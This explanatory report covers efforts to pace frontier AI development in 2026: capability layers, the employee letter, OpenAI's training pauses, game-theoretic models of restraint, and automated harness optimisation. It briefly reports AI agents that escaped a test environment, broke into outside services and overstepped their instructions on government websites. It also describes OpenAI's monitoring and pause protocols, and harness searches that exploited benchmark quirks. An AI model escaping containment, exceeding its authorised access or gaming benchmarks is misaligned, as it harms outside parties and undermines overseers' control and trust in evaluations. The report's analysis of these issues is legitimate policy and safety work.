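# Slowing AI capability progress without global coordination, and the gains that need little computing power

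## What makes an AI system more capable, and what a slowdown could restrain

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them. Researchers, campaigners and some of the companies' own employees have proposed ways to slow this work, usually to give safety research, security and law time to catch up. Most of the proposals target big training runs, the chips and data centres that supply computing power, or the few firms that own that hardware, all of which are large and easy to count.

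Pacing means deliberately controlling when developers build more capable AI systems, by slowing the work or stopping it for a time. A pause is one form of pacing, in which a developer or a whole industry stops a named activity for a limited period. A cap limits some measured quantity, such as the amount of arithmetic in a training run, and does not restrict anything below that limit. People who favour one of these do not always favour the others. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking for tools to pace frontier AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement did not call for a stop or a pause.

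AI systems also improve without larger training runs. Following one small job through a working system helps show where those improvements come from.

### One request, from model to finished file

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. An agent is an AI system that uses tools over many steps instead of answering once. In Bolin's example, a developer asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers.

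The model can understand this request because of pretraining, the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Its knowledge of programming languages and of what an architecture diagram looks like comes mostly from this stage. Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes (FLOP). For years, they improved models mainly by increasing training compute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining.

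After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant or agent. Developers fine-tune the model on worked examples and on pairs of better and worse answers. Increasingly, they also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a program or another model scores each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. For a coding agent, the score may be whether the software passes its tests.

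Running a model after its weights are fixed still takes computation, called inference compute. A model can use more of it on one request by writing out a longer chain of reasoning, or by producing several answers from which some procedure picks the best. This cost recurs with every use, whereas the cost of training is spread over all users. According to the research group Epoch AI, the price of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, so a capability that is expensive at first may not stay expensive.

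None of this yet edits a file. The model produces text, and something else has to turn the text into action. That is the job of the harness, the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) gives the short version as a formula, agent = model + harness. A fuller definition comes from Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*: the harness mediates between model output and external action, keeps state from one model call to the next, constrains which actions are possible, and holds memory and recovery procedures outside the model. In Codex the request goes round a loop:

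1. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will receive. This includes standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any instructions the developer keeps on file, and the request itself.
2. It sends the context to the model. What comes back is either a message for the developer or a request to run a tool.
3. In the example, the first output is a request for a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command.
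4. The harness appends the result to the context and calls the model again, now with the contents of the file included.
5. The cycle repeats, through whatever reading and editing the job takes, until the model's output contains no further tool request. The harness then shows the developer the closing message, which reports that the diagram is in place.

Someone or something also has to check the work. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats verification as a separate element, which may be done by the agent during the job or by the requester afterwards. A program can run tests on changed code, and a person or a second model can check a document against a list of requirements. In Bolin's example, the developer looks at the diagram and complains that something is missing, which starts the loop again.

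Much of the engineering is in details that the user never sees. Each call to the model includes the whole history of the conversation, so the context keeps growing, and every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can reach that limit halfway through a job. Once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Liu compared about thirteen agent systems and found that independently built harnesses used similar solutions. One was to delete stale tool results first, which takes little computing, and then have the model write a summary, which takes more. A better summary keeps the agent from losing track of its task, with no change to the model. Experiments are needed to find out how large such gains can be.

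Some of the context is ordinary prose. Coding agents read project files such as AGENTS.md, and "skill" files that describe how to do a particular kind of work. For the README job, such a file might specify the drawing format the team uses and the command that checks whether the page displays properly. Liu notes that people who know the work can review these files and edit them to change the agent's behaviour without retraining.

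The last ingredient is the digital environment, which includes the files, browsers, databases and programming interfaces the agent uses. If a project has good automatic tests, an agent can use them to find its own mistakes. If a website offers its data through a programming interface, the agent doesn't have to search through pages designed for people. These improvements often come from people with no connection to an AI company.

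### Who can improve each layer, and who would notice

For convenience, we treat these ingredients as six layers, with pretraining at the bottom and the environment at the top. The layers differ in ways that matter a good deal to anyone trying to slow AI down.

| Layer | Cost of an improvement | Who can make it | Visibility from outside | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Very high | Firms with large computing clusters | High: chips, buildings, electricity | Low, unless the developer publishes the weights |
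| Post-training | Modest to very high | The same firms, and others that start from published weights | Limited: it can resemble ordinary use of a model | Partial, through training on another model's outputs |
| Inference compute | Recurs with each use | Anyone who can pay for it | Total use shows, its purpose mostly does not | The technique is easy to copy, the chips are not |
| Harness | Programmers' time and test runs | AI companies, start-ups, individuals | Very low until someone publishes it | High: it is software |
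| Instructions and skill files | Hours of writing, plus tests | Any user | Very low | Very high: it is text |
| Digital environment | Varies, spread over many organisations | Software firms, website owners, public bodies | Often public, but hard to recognise as AI progress | High for open standards, low for private data |

A harness can spread quickly. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Nolan (2026) put the leak at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, and according to *Inside Claude Code*, users had copied the code more than 40,000 times before the company took it down. Anyone with a copy still needed a model, but a harness can work with different models. OpenAI publishes the Codex harness openly, and Bolin explains that a user can connect it to any service that implements the same interface.

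Knowledge about the lower layers also spreads, though less completely. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists several ways a trailing company can learn from a leader. It can read publications, pick up rumours, study how the leader's model behaves, or train on that model's outputs (distillation). Sometimes the company only needs to learn that something is possible.

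The layers are a simplification, since innovations do not fall cleanly into one of them. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how the software company Cursor trained its coding model, Composer 2.5, by reinforcement learning inside a simulated harness, so that post-training taught the model to work with one particular set of tools. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, argues that models in general are steadily absorbing into their weights what harnesses used to do. Harness changes can also overlap with inference compute. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, point out that a revised harness may simply sample five responses and take a majority vote, in which case part of the improvement comes from using more inference compute.

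### Low-compute is a matter of degree

A low-compute improvement is a capability gain that takes little computation to develop and does not need a large new training run. Rewriting a skill file is a clear example. Other improvements above the pretraining layer fit this definition less well, and some do not fit it at all.

Editing a harness takes almost no compute, but finding out whether the edit helped means running the model on a set of tasks, which uses inference compute. Ding and colleagues describe automated versions of this process, in which a model reads the records of earlier attempts and proposes several revised harnesses, the system tests each one on the whole task set, and the cycle repeats. As a modest illustration, four candidates, fifty tasks and ten rounds would require 2,000 task runs. This takes far less compute than training a frontier model, but the amount is not trivial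 when the tasks are long and the model is expensive to run. The compute needed to develop an improvement can also differ from the compute needed to use it. The majority vote takes a few minutes to program, but it multiplies the compute used for every answer by five.

Reinforcement learning can take substantial computing power, unlike some other ways of improving a model after pretraining. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the computing power used to develop Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models. The larger base model took about 1.12 million hours of processor (GPU) time. Turning it into an instruction-following assistant took about 7,000 more hours, while turning it into a reasoning model took about 97,000 and used 17 times as much energy as making the assistant. Most of that energy went into generating practice attempts, which averaged over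 10,000 tokens (word fragments) each. Still, post-training the reasoning model took only about 9% as many GPU hours as training the base model.

At some other developers, most of the compute goes into training after the initial pretraining. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had published. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, 85% of the model's total compute went into Cursor's own additional training and reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain cite a news report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which models attempt tasks. Reinforcement learning's share of compute may well keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a scaling law to experiments, which implies that developers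 with more total compute should spend a larger fraction of it on reinforcement learning, although this result is extrapolated to training runs that nobody carried out.

Morrison and colleagues also observe that generating practice attempts is the same computing job as serving a model to customers at scale. An inspector who could see only that chips were busy might have trouble telling the two apart.

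### Three things a measure might aim at

People who argue about slowing AI often conflate the size of training runs, the capability of models, and the capability of the systems built on those models.

Size is the easiest to state in numbers, but a rule has to specify which computing it counts. A limit on pretraining alone would miss most of the 85% of Composer's compute that Cursor added, while a limit on all the training behind the model would count nearly seven times the compute of the base model Cursor started from. A rule would also have to specify whether it counts experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax, over slightly different periods. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data and models that were never released.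 These figures are shares of spending rather than computation, and they come from three companies, but Morrison and colleagues found much the same for Olmo 3, where development work took 82% of the processor hours.

Developers estimate a model's capability from tests or from how well it predicts text. Capability depends on pretraining. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a model that predicted text better after pretraining also gained more from the reinforcement learning that followed. But capability can also rise a lot without a new pretrained base model. According to the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used a single base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone.

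Users and attackers use a whole system, which includes a model and its harness, tools, instructions and permissions. Liu argues that testing the model alone is therefore not enough to assess a deployed agent. Even if a limit on models held completely, the systems around them could keep improving, and a harness written after a model's release can give it abilities that its developer never tested.

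An assessment of any proposed measure should therefore cover both what it restrains and what continues while it is in force. For example, OpenAI could have complied fully with a 2024 rule against pretraining runs larger than GPT-4o's and still released o1, o3 and GPT-5, if SemiAnalysis described the company's methods correctly.

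## The July 2026 letter and OpenAI's pauses: why companies find it hard to slow alone

In "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, the employees ask only that the US government back international work on technical methods and institutions that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They write that the leading companies think they may soon automate AI research, that capabilities could then outrun human understanding and control, and that society may need more time. But they say every company and country faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down on its own.

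OpenAI slowed down on its own twice that year, pausing some of its training in July and again in September. These pauses help show how far the signatories' claim is true.

### Who signed, and what they left open

The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by company from the first evening, with 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. These were 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% respectively of the staff listed on LinkedIn.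 The Musk-founded developer xAI was absent. Only about 4% of the three companies' staff had signed, but thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, which would make the low share weak evidence of what other staff believe.

Management mostly supported the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A commenter under thezvi's post saw this support as a weakness. The commenter argued that employees' letters work when they pressure their own bosses, whereas this one has to persuade a US government that does not want to hand important decisions to international bodies.

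The signatories named no trigger for slowing down, no measure of pace and no particular restriction. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause", only the option of one. Tim Fist, whose comments thezvi summarises, noted that the letter also lacks the kind of evidence that would convince lawmakers. He would start with transparency, more expertise inside government and better enforcement of export controls on chips.

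The term "automated AI development" is also unclear. It most obviously includes AI systems that design and train their successors, but it also includes an agent that spends the night rewriting and testing harnesses, which needs no large training run. Tools that could control the pace of the first kind of work might not detect the second.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, thought the letter was too soft. He called "pace" a weasel word and doubted that security measures would work against a self-improving superintelligent system. He thought the signatories should have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. On that point thezvi preferred Soares's version, but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signatories.

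### Two pauses at OpenAI

A week before the letter came out, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave this incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was early evidence that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, was likely to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal policy on dangerous capabilities. That policy already committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level while it worked out safeguards, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

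The July pause was really several stoppages of different lengths:

- Straight after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reopened a restricted route for executing code fairly quickly.
- For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models that it meant to release.
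- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. When it announced the restart, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it was still withholding some smaller experimental runs.

Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued during the pause. In its account, OpenAI discusses reinforcement learning and tool use but doesn't mention halting pretraining. The pause therefore affected post-training and the company's internal use of its own models. Customers kept the models they already had, and anyone outside the company could keep improving a harness or a skill file for those models.

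OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its expanded monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Forlini reported that outside experts told Fortune the investigation of the break-in had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its two posts how much ground it lost to competitors, which is the loss that matters most for the signatories' argument. That loss cannot have been crippling, since Astra was on sale by 11 September, and *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use of it had led OpenAI to close its $200 subscription tier to new customers.

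OpenAI also made short pauses part of its routine. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, if staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

Anthropic at first maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had also temporarily paused some advanced training, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

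OpenAI's next pause began on 25 September. Hours earlier, the company had disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

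This pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and tool use for the company's most powerful models, with no date for resuming, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026). Four days into it, OpenAI released a new model that it rated as critical for cybersecurity. Pausing training does not delay models that are already trained, so the public may see no slowdown for at least a few weeks. On 23 October, four weeks after the pause began, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* specifies that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models.

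OpenAI's pauses show that a frontier company can stop important work for weeks without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI had selfish reasons for pausing. Hugging Face had reported the July intrusion to law enforcement, and another one could have driven away customers and brought in regulators. OpenAI also got most of the benefit of fixing its own test environments. The letter is about slowing down to reduce a danger that everyone shares, where the company that stops bears the whole burden and gets only part of the benefit. Two short pauses for repairs are weak evidence of whether a company would do that.

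### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this framing can make the problem look harder than it is.

He imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. You believe that if you build it first, the chance of human extinction is 50%, and that if your rival builds it first, the chance is 60%. If neither of you rushes, it falls to 10%. Carlsmith gives only these probabilities, so a payoff table needs a few more numbers, which are purely illustrative. Let extinction count as 0 and a world led by your side as 1. Suppose that you value a world led by the rival at 0.5 and a shared outcome at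 0.75, and that if both sides rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. Your expected payoffs, with the risk of extinction in brackets, are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 (10%) | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 (60%) |
| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 (50%) | average of 0.50 and 0.20 = 0.35 (55%) |

Your best choice is to do what the rival does. If it rushes, your payoff is 0.35 from rushing and 0.20 from holding back; if it holds back, your payoff is 0.675 from holding back and 0.50 from rushing. The rival faces the same choice if it believes that its own AI is the safer one. You can't both be right about that, but incentives depend on beliefs. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, both sides racing or both going slowly, because in each case neither side can gain by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after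 hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

Whether you face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much you dislike the rival's victory. Suppose you value your own victory at 1, a world led by the rival at *r*, and the shared outcome halfway between, at (1 + *r*)/2. When the rival holds back, holding back is worth 0.45(1 + *r*) to you and rushing is worth 0.5, so rushing is better only if *r* is below 1/9, or about 0.11. Below that point, rushing is better for you whatever the rival does, even though both of you would prefer mutual restraint to a race, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. A company that cared only about its own revenue would be close to this case, since a competitor's success earns it nothing. Most citizens would presumably care much less about which company won.

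Even in a stag hunt, cooperation takes some trust. With the numbers in the table, holding back is the better choice only if you think the rival is more than about 46% likely to do the same. Carlsmith warns that expectations can be self-fulfilling. If officials keep insisting that the other side will defect, each side's estimate drops below the threshold and both race.

A company can safely stop first if its rival can see that it has stopped, believes that it will stay stopped and has similar payoffs, because the rival's best reply is then to stop too. Going first is dangerous when the rival can't check or wants something different. OpenAI's competitors had little evidence beyond its own statements of what it had paused in July and for how long. Better monitoring would therefore help even before anyone signed an agreement, because it would make a company's decision to stop more credible.

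Carlsmith also describes a case in which the only stable outcome is for both sides to hold back. It can arise if your rushing adds a separate danger to the one your rival creates. Suppose both countries finish their systems and the two can fail independently. The chance that humanity survives both is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. With the values used above, your payoff from joining the race drops to 0.15, compared with 0.20 for staying out, so holding back is better even if your rival rushes.

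A mutual slowdown fails if one player does not believe in the extinction risk. If the chance of extinction is zero in every cell, rushing is the sceptic's better choice whatever the other player does. The sceptic also values a race and a mutual slowdown equally, at 0.75, so even a small loss from delay makes the race preferable. Such a player would not want an agreement even if everyone else were certain to keep it. The other player, who does fear extinction, then gets 0.20 from slowing alone or 0.35 from racing, and so joins the race.

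President Trump is a real player of this kind. Condon reports that he believes fears about AI are overblown. In September, after agreeing with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China. An American president who doubts the danger has less reason to ask how quickly China could close that gap.

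The payoff table also leaves out the harm caused by delay. Carlsmith includes it, because a safe superintelligence might prevent many deaths and other disasters that continue while the world waits. He puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year and the risk of a non-AI existential catastrophe at about 0.1% a year. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, delay would be worthwhile if each year cut the risk from misaligned AI by more than a threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. In his example, restraint lowers that risk from 50% to 10%. If that took ten years, the gain would average four percentage points a year, well above the threshold. He expects gains on that scale to last for years, though perhaps not for decades, and he criticises campaigners who would keep a pause in place until someone formally proved that continuing was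 safe.

### Restraint by one company and restraint by many

Carlsmith describes two options for a company that slows down alone. It can "burn" its lead, using its advantage over competitors to take more time over safety while staying in front. Or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. A company might drop out because it refuses to cause a catastrophe itself, even if it expects someone else to cause one, or because it hopes to ease the pressure on everyone else. It could then put more of its resources into safety research and publish the results.

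A company that is ahead can use its lead to slow down without anyone's permission, but only until the others catch up. It also has to race to build that lead, which shortens the leads of all the others. Dropping out of the race leaves the danger from the remaining companies in place. OpenAI's pauses are much more like using up a little of a lead than like dropping out. Some individuals have gone further than their employers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced in September that he was leaving rather than contribute to the race between Anthropic and OpenAI.

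Collective restraint means that several actors slow down because of an arrangement between them or because an outside authority makes them. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about regulation within one country, since governments exist partly to solve coordination problems that private companies cannot. There is no such authority over countries, and he is unsure whether one would be desirable, because a body strong enough to restrain AI everywhere would be very powerful. He also worries that restraint could give authoritarian states an advantage, or build up an overhang of unused progress that later reaches an unprepared society.

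He prefers repeated checks at each new level of capability to one long pause, partly because he doubts that a complete halt could last for decades. His reasons for doubt include the number of actors who might build dangerous AI and the difficulty of verifiably restricting research on algorithms. Large computing clusters depend on a narrow supply chain that governments can control, but a better training method doesn't. An agreement that covered every large cluster would still leave its members free to look for such methods, unless it also governed how they used the clusters.

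### Getting the companies to agree

By September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown, Condon notes. Anthropic had already asked for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June. In August Pachocki told reporters that it was time to build tools for coordinating pacing "across labs and across countries". In an essay published on 6 September and summarised by Outlook Business, he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become more common until the industry had shared safety standards. Within days Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui adds that they could be hard to persuade.

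Competition law is one obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. It generally restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint promise to delay new models could look like such an agreement. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, said that a coordinated slowdown "comes with a host of eg antitrust issues", but did not specify them. A government rule that applied to every company would not depend on an agreement between them, which may be one reason the signatories addressed their request to the US government.

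Verification is another obstacle to slowing alone. Outside experts told Nolan that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance to confirm that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Without it, each company would have to rely on what the others publish about themselves.

The government already had some power over releases. Nolan reports that in the two months before the letter, Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of one of its models. But a company that cannot release a model may still be able to use it internally, where automated AI research happens.

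Investors also have a stake. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A chief executive who agreed to slow down would have to explain the decision to shareholders, which would be easier if every competitor had to slow down too.

At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested more specifically that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They wanted to keep some competition, which they credit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Their concern about concentrated power is close to Carlsmith's worry about collective restraint. A pacing agreement would have to limit the race without turning the companies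 into a cartel.

An agreement to slow down would also have to settle who takes part. If the largest developers agreed to postpone their biggest training runs, their agreement would not bind the start-ups and individual programmers who build on their released models. A limit on large runs would also not stop the developers' own researchers from finding ways to get the same results with less computing power. When Penington signed the letter, he said he used to wish big training wins were easier to find, and "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

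## Rewriting the harness around an unchanged model

A programmer can improve an agent by rewriting its harness without changing the model's weights. Until recently people mostly did this by hand, reading the records of failed jobs, guessing at the cause, and changing a prompt or a tool. In 2026 several research groups gave this work to a second model and measured how much a better harness raised the agent's score. In some cases the score more than tripled, and in others it didn't change.

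### A search, step by step

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, describe an agent that handles a company's requests for equipment. It looks up prices, checks each department's budget and replies to the managers. Gemma-4-26b-a4b, a small model with published weights, got 75.0% of these jobs right in a general-purpose harness, while the far more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97.3%. The researchers then ran an automated search for a harness that would suit the small model better:

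1. The search program picks a harness from the pool of those already tried, which at first contains only the original. It runs the small model in that harness on a batch of training tasks and saves complete records, including every tool call and the final score.
2. A strong model, here Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the records, the harness's source code and notes on earlier attempts, and works out what went wrong. In this case the small model had trouble planning the job and choosing from a long list of tools, and it sometimes got stuck in a loop.
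3. The strong model edits the harness. It can rewrite instructions, add or remove tools, change what stays in the context, or write control code that runs before or after a tool call.
4. The program checks that the new code works at all, then runs the small model on the same batch again. If the score improves, it tests the new harness on a separate set of validation tasks.
5. If the new harness beats earlier candidates, it joins the pool, and the cycle repeats until the money runs out. The researchers then take the harness with the best validation score and measure it on tasks that the search never used.

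After 23 rounds, the search had produced a fixed plan for the job, a shorter list of tools, and a small program that blocks the agent from sending the same person the same message twice. With this harness, the small model got 98.3% of the jobs right, at 8% of Gemini's cost per job.

### What a search costs

Yang and colleagues allowed $20 for each search to cover the strong model's analysis and all the test runs. They ran three searches for each of 21 combinations of task and small model, at a total cost of $1,260. On average, a search paid for itself after 13 jobs.

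Training a model costs far more than a $20 harness search. The larger Olmo 3 base model, which is small compared with a frontier model, took 1.12 million GPU hours to train. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU hour, that comes to more than $2.2 million, enough for about 110,000 searches.

Harness searches vary greatly in size. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) describes one that stops after a model with 7 billion parameters has made 64 attempts at a task. In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 46,080 attempts to search for a better mathematics harness, though with a model of only 2 billion parameters. They also improved the same small models by training their weights. On questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia, the harness search matched the best result of weight training with 5.79% as many attempts. But they didn't count the computing used by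 the strong model that proposed the harness edits, so the real saving was smaller.

These prices also exclude the cost of training the strong model. Anyone who runs a search can use that model's abilities for the price of some queries, and could keep doing so during a pause in training.

Researchers disagree about how strong the editing model has to be. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, tried seven models as editors and found that the best and worst differed by at most 3.1 percentage points on any of three benchmarks. For one task, Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, wrote a skill file with the same sequence of steps as one by Claude Opus 4.6. But Yang and colleagues got worse harnesses when they replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, even though they could afford more rounds. The results may differ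 because Lin and colleagues let their editors change only skill files, prompts and stored memories, whereas Yang and colleagues also let theirs write tools and control code.

### The same models in different harnesses

*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested two frontier models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, on three kinds of work. Each model worked first in a minimal harness, with a fixed prompt and a single tool for running commands, and then in a harness specialised for that kind of work. An automated search had developed the specialised harnesses by testing them on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B.

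| Work | Model | Minimal harness | Specialised harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld: jobs that involve several simulated apps | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.0% | 91.1% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 94.6% |
| USPTO: finding the starting chemicals for a reaction | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.0% | 56.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| SpreadsheetBench: editing real spreadsheets | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.0% | 77.0% |
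| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 84.0% |

On AppWorld, the specialised harness closed three-quarters of the gap between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's small drop is probably noise, since the score counts 56 scenarios and the drop amounts to one scenario in a single run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained nine. On the chemistry task both models gained a lot. Unlike the minimal harness, the specialised harness for that task contains knowledge about types of reaction and software that checks whether a proposed molecule is valid.

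In another use of the specialised harness, Ye and colleagues had a second copy of the same model check each proposed action against the harness's guidance and correct it where necessary. The average score across the six rows was 68.6% in the minimal harness, 78.1% in the specialised harness and 81.1% with the reviewer. A reviewer without the guidance scored only 69.2%, so most of the benefit came from the guidance the search had produced, and little from the extra computing.

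Small models doing office work gained the most in these experiments. Across Yang and colleagues' seven tasks, Gemma's average rose from 31.4% to 80.2%, or 89% of Gemini's score, and each job cost about 7 cents instead of $1.74. Harness searches significantly improved 16 of the 21 combinations of task and model, and seven of them caught up with Gemini.

Some of this gain reflects a bad starting point. On one task, finding anomalies in sensor data, Gemma went from 5.0% to 99.4%, so the general-purpose harness must have been nearly unusable for it. The researchers also didn't search for a better harness for Gemini, so they compared small models in optimised harnesses with a large model in an unoptimised one. And the gains depended on repetition. When the researchers varied how many different workflows a task contained, accuracy in the optimised harnesses fell from 89.1% with the least variety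 to 68.0% with the most.

Even so, cheaper agents could weaken measures that restrict computing power. At these prices, a company could complete about 24 times as many routine jobs for the same money. A limit on chips would still have some effect, but companies could do considerably more work under it.

### How much of the gain lasts

A search that keeps whatever raises the score will also keep tricks that work only on the test. Ding and colleagues measured this in 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, 21 of which showed a statistically significant gain. They split each gain into three parts. First, they gave the original harness as much inference compute as the new one used, and attributed any improvement to the extra compute. Next, they disabled tricks in the new harness that exploited quirks of the benchmark, and counted the resulting drop in score as overfitting. The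 rest is an upper limit on real improvement, because they may have missed some tricks.

On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%, which leaves at most about a third for improvements that might carry over to other work.

LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics, shows how a search can go wrong. In 21 of the 35 questions used for the search, one option was a stock sentence stating that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. In all 21, that option was the right answer. All three search methods found this pattern and built the shortcut into the harness. One very small model then correctly answered all 53 test questions containing the sentence, but only 31% of the other 71. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, two of the new harnesses became fixed programs that never called a model, and they scored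 100% on the search tasks.

Testing on fresh questions doesn't fully solve this problem, because new questions from the same benchmark often have the same quirks. The fixed programs for ALFWorld also did well on its fresh tasks, but Ding and colleagues think the strong model that wrote them may have had prior knowledge of the benchmark.

The results were better on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real faults in software projects. In all five settings with a significant improvement, most of the gain remained after both corrections. But in two of the five, the new harness did worse than the original on fresh tasks, so a gain may not generalize even when no tricks can be detected.

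*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared harness search with the simpler method of letting the model try each task several times. It used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and gave each method five attempts per task. Three models averaged 68.2% with one attempt in the original harness. Without access to the benchmark's tests, they averaged 67.4% with harness search and 72.3% with five separate attempts from which the model chose the best. When both methods could use the tests, harness search averaged 69.7% and separate attempts averaged 82.0%.

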